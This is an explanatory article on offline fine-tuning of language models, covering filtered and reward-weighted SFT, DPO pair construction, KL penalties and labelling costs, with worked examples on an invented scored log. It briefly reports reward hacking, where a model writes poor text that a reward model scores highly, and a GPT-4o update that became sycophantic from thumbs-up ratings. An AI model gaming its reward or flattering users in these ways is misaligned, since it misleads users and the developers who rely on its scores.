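# Offline fine-tuning of language models: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and goal-conditioned training

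## Offline fine-tuning and the feedback it learns from

Offline fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a dataset collected beforehand, and the model generates no new responses during training. In a common case, the dataset is a log of prompts and responses with a quality score for each response, and the developer wants a model that answers better than the log does on average. Three families of methods aim to produce such a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes chosen responses more likely, usually those with the highest scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) puts a description of each response's quality before the response during training, so that a user can later ask for high quality. All three can start from the same log, but they use different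 amounts of the information in its scores.

### What fine-tuning changes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

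The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole response. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Kasy (2026), in *Large Language Models and Transformers*, describes question answering as a probability distribution over answer sequences given the question. Multiplying token probabilities produces very small numbers. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, so training code adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

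The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A prompt can also shift the probabilities, but only while it stays in the context, and it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning does change them, so its effects persist into every later conversation. Because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, a training step that makes one response more likely will usually change the probabilities of responses to other prompts. Developers rely on this to improve answers to prompts that are not in the log, but it is also how fine-tuning damages responses that nobody is checking.

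Offline fine-tuning on a scored log usually starts from a model that developers have already trained with SFT on instructions and answers. Before that step, a model pretrained to predict the next token of web text tends to continue a request rather than answer it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a similar request about gravity.

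Training every weight takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-13 correction to it has about 106,000 trainable numbers.

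### Offline and online training

An online method generates and scores new responses during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them against its reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) formally defines an online method for pairs of responses. Each round produces two new responses, at least one of them from the current model, and adds the pair with its preference label to a growing dataset.

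Training is offline if all the responses were written before it began, regardless of who wrote them. It is still offline if a developer has the starting model answer every prompt in a collection, scores the answers and then trains on that fixed set. In that case the data match the model's own writing exactly at the first training step, but less and less as the weights change. *BPO* (2024) makes the same distinction and adds a narrower term, on-policy, for training that consistently uses samples from the current model. An online method may not be on-policy, for instance if it reuses samples from a few updates back.

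In practice, training can fall between offline and online, as when a team collects a new log every month and retrains on it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly refreshed dataset is effectively an online one.

### Scores, labels and pairs

Graded feedback is a score or an ordered category attached to a single response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical 1-to-5 scale for human raters, where 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Customer star ratings have the same form. Software can also produce graded feedback. For example, a classifier can estimate how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a timer can measure how fast a program runs.

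Binary feedback is a good-or-bad label on a single response. A familiar source is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should, also give a binary label if the developer records only whether the code passed them all. If the developer records the share of tests it passed, the label is graded.

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Some chat products collect pairs by showing a user two answers and asking which is better. Pairs also come from automatic checks. Lambert notes that in mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can still be poor. Jurafsky and Martin print a pair from a public dataset in which the prompt asks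 whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The chosen answer claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies, and the rejected answer is "Yes."

All of these signals are imperfect measures of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update was trained online, but a log of the same ratings would have introduced the same bias into offline training.

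Here is a small invented log for following what each method does. It has ten responses to seven prompts, each scored from 0 to 1, and the mean score is 0.635.

| Prompt | Scores of the logged responses |
|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90 |
| B | 0.85, 0.40 |
| C | 0.80 |
| D | 0.70, 0.65 |
| E | 0.60 |
| F | 0.30 |
| G | 0.20 |

Turning the scores into binary labels requires only a cutoff. If "good" means 0.80 or more, four responses are good (both for A, the better one for B, and the one for C) and six are bad. The responses at 0.95 and 0.80 now have the same label, as do those at 0.70 and 0.20, although the 0.70 response is much closer to the good group than to G's. The scores can't be recovered from the labels, because any log with the same four responses at or above the cutoff and the same six below it would give the same labels.

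Turning the scores into pairs is just as easy, but it only works for prompts with two responses, which here are A, B and D. This leaves out the responses to C, E, F and G, which are four of the ten. The gap between the two scores is 0.45 for B and 0.05 each for A and D, but the bare pairs do not record its size. The second-best response in the log, which scored 0.90, becomes a *rejected* response, while D's response that scored 0.70 becomes a chosen one.

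These pairs don't determine the scores either. Subtracting 0.5 from both of A's scores would move A from the best-answered prompt to one of the worst, but its pair would stay the same. Squaring every score in the log would change all the gaps but none of the pairs. If a hundred people compare the same two responses, the share who prefer the first gives a rough idea of the size of the gap, if we assume a model of how people choose. But even then, the comparisons only determine differences within a prompt, not whether both answers were excellent or both were poor.

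Developers sometimes collect data on how strongly raters prefer one response to another, then discard the strength and keep only the preference. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters compared two responses on an 8-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The developers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two responses before training.

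There is some evidence that the lost information matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared training on toxicity ratings from 5-point, 3-point and binary scales. All three reduced toxicity relative to an untuned model. The effect size was -0.242 with the 5-point scale and -0.198 with the binary one, so the finer scale was about 22% more effective (p = 0.0141). The 3-point scale's advantage over the binary one was only marginally significant, and the comparison covers only toxicity ratings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports a similar gain in general chat quality, with models trained on graded feedback scoring higher in preference ratings and on preference-based benchmarks.

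Pairs derived from scores may not match the pairs people would have picked directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and direct rankings of the same responses and found that the two could contradict each other in about 60% of the data. Ties seem to explain much of this. Human annotators' ratings tied in 40.8% of cases, while the annotators declared a tie in 30.9% when asked for a ranking directly. When the ratings did differ, they agreed with the ranking more often than not. A developer who builds pairs from scores should therefore probably distrust small gaps. In the invented log, that would put A and D in doubt and leave one solid pair.

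### Reward models, reference models and KL divergence

Unlike a logged response, a response that the model writes during training has no score yet. Waiting for a person to rate it is slow, so many online methods use a reward model, a second model that learns from past feedback to predict the score a response would receive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences and warns that training can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model produces poor or unnatural text that the reward model rates highly.

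The usual brake is a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and during training compares the probabilities of the two. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new distribution $p$ and a reference distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

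which is the average, over outputs drawn from the new model, of how much more likely (in logarithms) the new model makes them than the reference does. It is zero if the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Take the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", treat them as the only ones, and suppose that fine-tuning moves their probabilities from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. With natural logarithms the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.147. In the other direction it is about 0.166, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and it matters which model comes first. For whole responses nobody can sum over every possible text, and training code estimates the divergence from samples.

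*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) writes out the standard objective that combines these parts. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ the model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the price of drift. With a small $\beta$ the model can go a long way in search of reward, and with a large one it stays close to home. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the reference model and $\beta$. Plain SFT needs neither, though a developer can add a KL penalty to it.

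### A study that compares the three families

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared SFT, DPO and GCSL on the same tasks to find out whether a model trained with the score as an explicit goal can beat one trained on the best-scored responses or on pairs, when no new data arrive during training. They ran the main experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (4 billion parameters) and repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion). Both models are small and already follow instructions. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 13, sorted scores into five bins with roughly equal numbers of responses, and ran each experiment with three random seeds, which is enough for an average but gives only a rough idea of the spread. The first task is to write non-toxic text. The Qwen model answered 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts,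 a collection designed to draw out toxic language, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the answers. For this task they also added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. The second task is to write Python code that is both correct and fast. It uses 20,000 task-and-solution examples from the Mercury benchmark and its Beyond Score, which rates a program's efficiency against reference solutions and gives zero to code that fails its tests. The third task is to recommend CDs and vinyl records from a customer's purchase history, and the feedback is the customer's own rating of 1 to 5 in Amazon's reviews. Li and colleagues proposed the GCSL variants they tested, so any independent results carry extra weight.

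## Supervised fine-tuning on the best-scored responses

The simplest use of a scored log is filtered SFT. The developer picks a cutoff, keeps the responses whose scores pass it, and trains the model to reproduce them. This method needs only one response per prompt and uses the same training code as ordinary next-token prediction.

### The loss and the cut

For $N$ selected responses, where response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ has $T_i$ tokens, SFT minimises

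$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token in the logged response. If the logged text continues "So long and thanks for" with "all the", and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77, the loss is 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. A training step that raises the 0.44 to 0.50 lowers the loss to 0.95. A response's score determines whether the response is included in the sum, but does not appear in the formula.

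*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this recipe for language models. In each round, the current model writes $K$ responses to every prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the best response to each prompt. The next round starts from the improved model. RAFT is therefore an online method, and filtered SFT on a log is roughly one round of RAFT without the generation step.

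RAFT also ranks responses within each prompt, while the usual offline practice applies one cutoff to the whole log. In the invented log from the previous section, keeping the best response to each prompt leaves seven responses with a mean score of 0.629, slightly below the log's mean of 0.635, because five of the seven prompts have only one or two mediocre or poor answers, or a single answer, which is kept whatever its score. Ranking within a prompt works for RAFT because it can draw 8, 16 or 32 responses for each prompt and keep the best.

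A global cutoff gives a higher average but leaves out prompts. Here is the same log at four cutoffs:

| Share kept | Scores kept | Prompts covered | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60% | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 | A, B, C, D | 0.81 |
| Top 40% | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | A, B, C | 0.875 |
| Top 30% | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | A, B | 0.90 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 | A | 0.95 |

Like any binary label, the top-three cutoff treats scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 as equal and discards 0.80 along with 0.20. It also leaves the model with no examples for prompts C to G. If F and G scored badly because they are hard, the filter has removed the hard prompts, and part of the rise in the mean score comes from this change in prompts.

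### Why imitation tends towards the subset's average

Li and colleagues argue that SFT tends to bring a model to the average quality of the responses it imitates, and they derive this from the loss. Let $d(x)$ be the share of the selected subset that belongs to prompt $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of that prompt's selected responses that are $y$. Since $-\log \pi_\theta = -\log q + \log(q/\pi_\theta)$, the loss splits into two parts:

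$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = C + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)}_{\epsilon(\theta)}.$$

The constant $C$ measures how varied the selected responses are. In the top-three subset, prompt A has two responses and accounts for two thirds of the data, so $C$ is ⅔ × ln 2, or about 0.46. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model's distribution equals $q$. Such a model would always answer B with the 0.85 response. It would answer A with the 0.95 response half the time and the 0.90 response the other half, because the loss doesn't favour the higher-scored one. With prompts in the same proportions as in the subset, its average score would be 0.90.

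A trained model never matches $q$ exactly, so Li and colleagues also bound how far its quality can be from the average. If $J$ is the model's expected score on the selected prompts, $\bar r$ the subset's mean, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ the ends of the scale, then

$$|J - \bar r| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have a KL divergence of $\epsilon$, the probabilities they give to any set of responses differ by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The expected score changes most when all of that probability moves from the worst possible response to the best, so it changes by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ times the range of scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 gives a bound of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1, so a model that close to the top-three subset has an average score between 0.80 and 1.00 on prompts A and B. At a divergence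 of 0.005, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.95.

These are very small divergences for whole responses. If a prompt has only one selected response, $q$ puts all its probability on that response, and the divergence is the model's loss on it. For a divergence of 0.02, the model would have to give that exact text a probability of 98%. A model that gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of about 21, and the bound then allows the average score to be off by 3.2 on a scale 1 wide. The bound is therefore informative for a log with one response per prompt only if the model has nearly memorised the log. Li and colleagues' toxicity data has this form, because their model wrote one response to each training prompt. Their code data has more than ten solutions per task on average before any cut, so there the argument applies to something closer to ordinary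 training.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis covers only the prompts in the selected subset and sets no ceiling on quality for new prompts. A model could learn something general from good examples and do better on new prompts than the examples' average, or it could do worse. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B for one pass on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model gave the preferred responses an average score of 1.873. The trained model averaged 0.772 on held-out prompts, up from -0.435 before training but well below the responses it imitated.

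Dong and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to poor coverage. According to the theory of offline learning, a model is guaranteed to compete with the best possible model only if the dataset includes the responses that the best model would give, and there are far too many possible responses for a log to ensure this. So in practice, the trained model often seems to fall short of the subset's average rather than being limited by it. The argument that this average is an upper limit is still correct that the loss does not reward exceeding it. The same argument applies to a goal-conditioned model at any single goal. A later section considers whether training on several threshold goals avoids this problem.

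### Choosing the cutoff

A stricter cutoff raises the average score of the training subset but leaves fewer examples. Li and colleagues trained SFT models on shares from the top 60% down to the top 10% of the log, for both toxicity and code. That meant 51,000 down to 8,500 of the 85,000 toxicity examples, and 12,000 down to 2,000 programs for code. The results varied a lot with the share. Li and colleagues' own threshold-goal method beat SFT at every share they tried, which makes it less likely that an unlucky cutoff explains its lead.

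Their main comparison used the top 25%. In the recommendation task, they instead kept every purchase rated 3 or more out of 5, a common convention in that field.

The right share of responses to keep depends on how much the model gains from more examples and how much harm the weaker ones do, so the developer has to find it by training at several cutoffs and comparing the results on held-out prompts. Each cutoff requires another training run, and one SFT run on the code data took Li and colleagues 11.6 hours. It would also make sense to check which prompts remain after the cut. If most of the hard ones are gone, a separate cutoff for each prompt or type of prompt may be better than a global one, as long as there are enough responses to choose from.

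### Weighting instead of cutting

A developer can also keep more of the log and give better responses more weight, most crudely by repeating them. Li and colleagues tried this as a control for their own method. They repeated each response one to five times, depending on its score bin, dropped those below the median and ran plain SFT. This did somewhat better than the top-25% cut, with a Beyond Score of 0.598 against 0.563 on code and a smaller improvement on toxicity.

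Reward-weighted SFT does the same thing continuously, by multiplying each response's log-probability by its score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RW}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A response that scored 0.90 now counts 4.5 times as much as one that scored 0.20. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that minimising this loss is the same as imitating a reweighted version of the data, in which each response's share is proportional to its original share times its reward. Filtered SFT is the special case where every kept response has a reward of 1.

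The subset-average argument therefore also applies here, with a weighted average in place of the plain one. For the invented log, the weighted average is 0.73. This is better than the log's plain average of 0.635 but far below the top three's 0.90, because weights between 0.2 and 0.95 select much more gently than a cutoff. Weighting only the top three responses raises their average only slightly, to 0.902. So weighting preserves the information in the scores, but using raw scores as weights may favour the better responses only weakly.

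Raw weights have two other weaknesses. First, they depend on where the scale starts. If every score in the log were 9 points higher, the weights would run from 9.2 to 9.95 and the method would be close to plain SFT on the whole log. Second, any positive weight, however small, makes a response more likely. Prompt G has only its 0.20 response, so with enough training the model will still learn to reproduce it.

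#### The link to reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect both the cut and the weights to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise the expected reward of its own responses. A log contains responses from some other source, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which might be an earlier model or a person. The expected reward can still be written as an average over those responses, if each is corrected for how much more or less likely the trained model would be to write it:

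$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Replacing the ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $1 + \log u$ can therefore only lower the value, as long as no reward is negative. This leaves

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

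The term on the right is the reward-weighted SFT objective. If the reward is 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it, the term becomes the filtered SFT objective. So both methods maximise a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective.

The bound is exact only if the ratio is 1 everywhere, meaning that the trained model gives each response the same probability as the source of the log did. If the model has made a response twice as likely, the bound replaces the ratio of 2 with 1.69, and it replaces a ratio of 5 with 2.61. The further the model moves from the source of the log, the less closely the bound matches the expected reward.

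The bound still gives a useful guarantee. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, note that it equals the true objective at the starting point, so any model that raises the bound from there must also have a higher expected reward than the source of the log. But the guarantee is about averages over all the responses the source might have written. A finite log only estimates those averages, and a model can raise its score on the estimate by memorising the log.

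For filtered SFT, the bound applies to the pass-or-fail reward that the cutoff created. Under that reward, responses scored 0.85 and 0.95 both count as 1, so a model that imitates the top three perfectly has already achieved the maximum. Qin and Springenberg's result therefore doesn't conflict with the subset-average argument, which measures quality on the original scale. With graded rewards, even perfect reward-weighted SFT falls short of the maximum. For prompt B, it would write the 0.85 response 68% of the time and the 0.40 response 32% of the time, while reinforcement learning choosing between the same two would always write the better one.

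Qin and Springenberg propose two ways to tighten the bound. The first, SFT(Q), samples training examples in proportion to their quality scores, which on average has the same effect as multiplying the loss by the score. The second, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), weights each selected response by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the weight for each token as $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and clips it to between 0.2 and 1.8. Some such limit is necessary because the ratios for each token multiply over a whole response. If each of 200 tokens becomes just 1% more likely, the whole response becomes more than seven times as likely.

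In plain iw-SFT, the scores still affect training only through the choice of which responses to keep, because the ratio contains no quality score. Qin and Springenberg describe the method as adaptive filtering, because it should put more and more weight on preferred examples. However, it will favour the 0.95 response over the 0.85 one only if the better response happens to be easier for the model to learn.

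A model trained with iw-SFT scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematics students, and beat standard SFT on the same data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested iw-SFT independently and found that it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 11.25% to 17.64%. However, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 73.94 to 43.92. The paper's own method reached 22.50% on the AIME and kept an IFEval score of 71.32.

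#### A direct test of weights against a cut

Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison between weighting responses by their graded scores and keeping only the best-scored ones. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work through each question in a three-step conversation, three times at different temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). GPT-4o, a larger model, then rated each conversation from 0 to 10. All the methods drew their training data from these conversations. The researchers' own method, ReFit, weights each conversation by its rating, while the comparison method, STaR-GATE, runs SFT on only the best-rated ones.

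They also tested SWiFt, a variant of ReFit that addresses the problem of where the scale starts. For each prompt, it subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so each response is scored relative to other answers to the same prompt. Below-average responses get negative weights, and training makes them less likely.

This table shows the share of questions answered correctly when the prompt asked the model to give its reasoning:

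| Dataset | SFT on the best (STaR-GATE) | Weighted by score (ReFit) | Weighted by standardised score (SWiFt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.799 |
| MMLU | 0.600 | 0.710 | 0.703 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.681 |
| SciQA | 0.819 | 0.916 | 0.925 |
| CoSQL | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| MathDial | 0.047 | 0.087 | 0.193 |

Standard errors are mostly between 0.02 and 0.04, so the gains are fairly clear on ARC and SciQA but not on OpenBookQA and CoSQL. Without the request for reasoning, SWiFt's advantage shrank. STaR-GATE scored slightly higher than SWiFt on ARC (0.797 against 0.778), and the two were within a standard error of each other on OpenBookQA and MMLU. SWiFt had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve comparisons.

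The weighted methods trained on the ratings, yet on CoSQL with reasoning, SWiFt's conversations had a lower average rating (4.87) than those of STaR-GATE (5.28) or the untuned model (5.65). SWiFt's accuracy, however, was more than triple the untuned model's 0.20. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute their gains to using the whole reward signal rather than thresholding it. That is plausible for accuracy, but results like CoSQL's make it hard to credit the gains simply to better optimisation of the reward.

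Standardising, like building preference pairs, only works for prompts with at least two responses. It also discards how far apart the best and worst scores are. With exactly two responses, the standardised scores are always +0.71 and -0.71, so they hold no more information than a preference pair. With three, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the weights also reflect whether the middle response is closer to the best or the worst.

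Negative weights also break the guarantee described above, since the inequality requires rewards of zero or more. They can also destabilise training, because the loss keeps falling without limit as the probability of a negatively weighted response approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes removing the negative examples as a simple way to avoid this failure, but one that keeps the model closer to the data and limits how much it can improve before it needs new responses.

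### Weights from the model's own probabilities

Two methods from 2025 look similar to reward-weighted SFT but use no quality scores. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) introduced dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, to reduce the influence of very unlikely tokens. In ordinary SFT, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's probability $p$ is $-1/p$, which is about -2.3 for a token at 0.44 and -12.5 for one at 0.08. Multiplying by $p$ makes the slope -1 for both. Wu and colleagues argue that the large slopes lead SFT to overfit rare details of the training text.

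On five maths benchmarks, DFT with 100,000 training examples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.66 points, while SFT raised it by 2.09. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found large gains in maths, but not in medicine. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, SFT raised average accuracy from 31.38% to 33.37%, while DFT lowered it to 29.19%. They trace the problem to a feedback loop in which DFT gives likely tokens more weight, which makes them even more likely, and the model drifts from its starting point.

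The anchored version adds a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model and scored 42.03% on the same medical data. Ordinary SFT with a KL penalty scored only 30.95%, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the result.

These methods address a different problem from that of a developer with a scored log. DFT would give more weight to a response scored 0.20 in familiar wording than to one scored 0.95 in unusual wording. It can replace the ordinary SFT loss, but the developer still has to use the scores to select good responses first.

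## Building preference pairs, and what they cost

A preference pair requires two answers to the same prompt, but the invented log has only one each for prompts C, E, F and G. Before using these responses, the developer has to get a second answer to each prompt and compare it with the logged one.

### Where pairs come from

The most direct way to build a preference pair is to have a person read two answers and pick the better one. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators read each prompt with two responses, rated both, and then chose one of six options, ranging from the first being much better to the second being much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart,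 and the 22% where the average rounded to zero, meaning no clear preference. That left 7,118 pairs.

Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 before this cleaning to 0.878 after it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the rise occurred because the cleaning removes conflicting judgements, so the lower figure is a better guide to how often people see the same difference between two answers.

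A language model can compare the answers instead. Its choice may depend on which answer comes first, so *Peering Through Preferences* showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped. Ties made up 47.1% of the pairs, and a preference method can't train on them. On a sample of 500 pairs, the model agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. These figures count half an agreement when only one side declared a tie. The model matched the majority almost as well as another person did, but neither was very reliable.

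A developer with scored answers can skip the comparison and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Five scored answers to a prompt give ten possible pairs, so the developer needs a rule for which to keep. For toxicity, Li and colleagues kept the pair with the widest gap in scores. For code, they kept the five pairs per task with the largest differences in running time.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web. A larger language model scored several of its attempts at each task, and the researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst. For example, scores of 9, 8, 5 and 3 give four pairs: 9 over 5, 9 over 3, 8 over 5 and 8 over 3. Removing pairs with equal scores left about 21,000. DPO on these pairs raised the model's results on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9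 points over SFT alone. This doesn't show that DPO on pairs works better than a further round of SFT on the best attempts.

### The price of generating and judging

In the toxicity experiment, Li and colleagues built the DPO pairs by generating and scoring five answers to each of 85,000 prompts, or 425,000 answers in total, against 85,000 for SFT or GCSL. Each pair used only two of the five answers, so 255,000 scored answers went unused. DPO also had a larger pool to select from, and the experiment doesn't include an SFT run with as many generated answers, which could have trained on the best of five for every prompt. This is much less of a problem for code, because the Mercury benchmark supplies many solutions to each task.

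Judging the answers adds a further cost. The first three rows of this table use figures from *Peering Through Preferences*. The last row uses *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which reports the cost of judging the answers for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model.

| Who judged | Total cost | Amount judged | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, ratings and comparisons | $1,000 | 6,000 labels | 16.7 cents |
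| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ratings | $150 | 24,600 answers | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, comparisons in both orders | $600 | 46,500 pairs | 1.3 cents |
| GPT-4o, scores for several answers per prompt | about $10,000 | 271,000 prompts | 3.7 cents |

These prices are from 2023 and 2024, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts. A label from a person cost 13 to 27 times as much as one from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The human annotators earned $18 an hour, or about 33 seconds per label if the whole $1,000 went on wages. Wang and colleagues' annotators also rated several qualities and gave written reasons, so each judgement must have taken much longer. Their 7,118 pairs came from roughly 10,000 candidates and 30,000 to 50,000 individual judgements.

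The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of ratings as the number of answers increases. For a prompt with five answers, rating each answer takes five ratings and costs about 3 cents at GPT-3.5-Turbo's prices, while comparing every pair takes ten comparisons and costs about 13 cents.

AI judging therefore makes pairs cheap when the log already has two or more answers per prompt and the judge can read them in a single query. It doesn't reduce the cost of producing the answers, which is the larger part for a research agent. In a sample of Zhou and colleagues' questions, a strong model needed an average of 11.2 tool calls to reach an answer. At that rate, the four attempts behind one task's pairs would take about 45 calls. Zhou and colleagues put the cost of search calls at zero for their offline training, compared with about $350 for 50 steps of an online method. That saving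 applies to each further training run on the same data, but somebody still has to pay for the searches that produced the attempts.

### Choosing which pairs to make

Most of the answers that Li and colleagues generated for DPO were never used in training, which suggests that better selection could save a lot. One option is to select among the answers to each prompt. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, worked on adapting models to individual users, where a dataset usually has only one response per prompt. Developers in that field often generate a pool of candidates and pair those with the highest and lowest probability under the model, relative to its starting point. Jin and colleagues object that the least likely answer tends to be so easy to distinguish from the other that the model learns little from the pair. The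 model's probabilities may also be unrelated to what the user wants.

They calculate instead how much a single DPO step should improve expected quality. If $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the scores of the better and worse answers, the improvement at the start of training is approximately

$$\delta \approx c\,(q^+ - q^-),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. By this estimate, B's pair in the invented log, with a gap of 0.45, would help nine times as much as A's or D's, with gaps of 0.05. The formula supports Li and colleagues' choice of the widest gap. It assumes that the updates for different answers are about the same size and barely interact, and it only describes the first step.

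As training continues, a wide score gap can become a poor guide to a pair's value. If the model already strongly favours the better answer, training on the pair will change it little. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that select pairs by score gap alone for this reason. Its method, DOTA, estimates a pair's value from the relative probabilities that the current model gives to the two answers. DOTA also selects prompts before generating answers, whereas earlier methods generated every pair and then discarded most.

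DOTA cut total computation by a factor of three on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, without reducing quality across 13 tasks. It is an online method. A developer who wants a fixed dataset could also choose prompts first, but would have to choose them all with the starting model. Even cutting the 425,000 toxicity answers to a third would leave about 142,000, well above the 85,000 that SFT needed.

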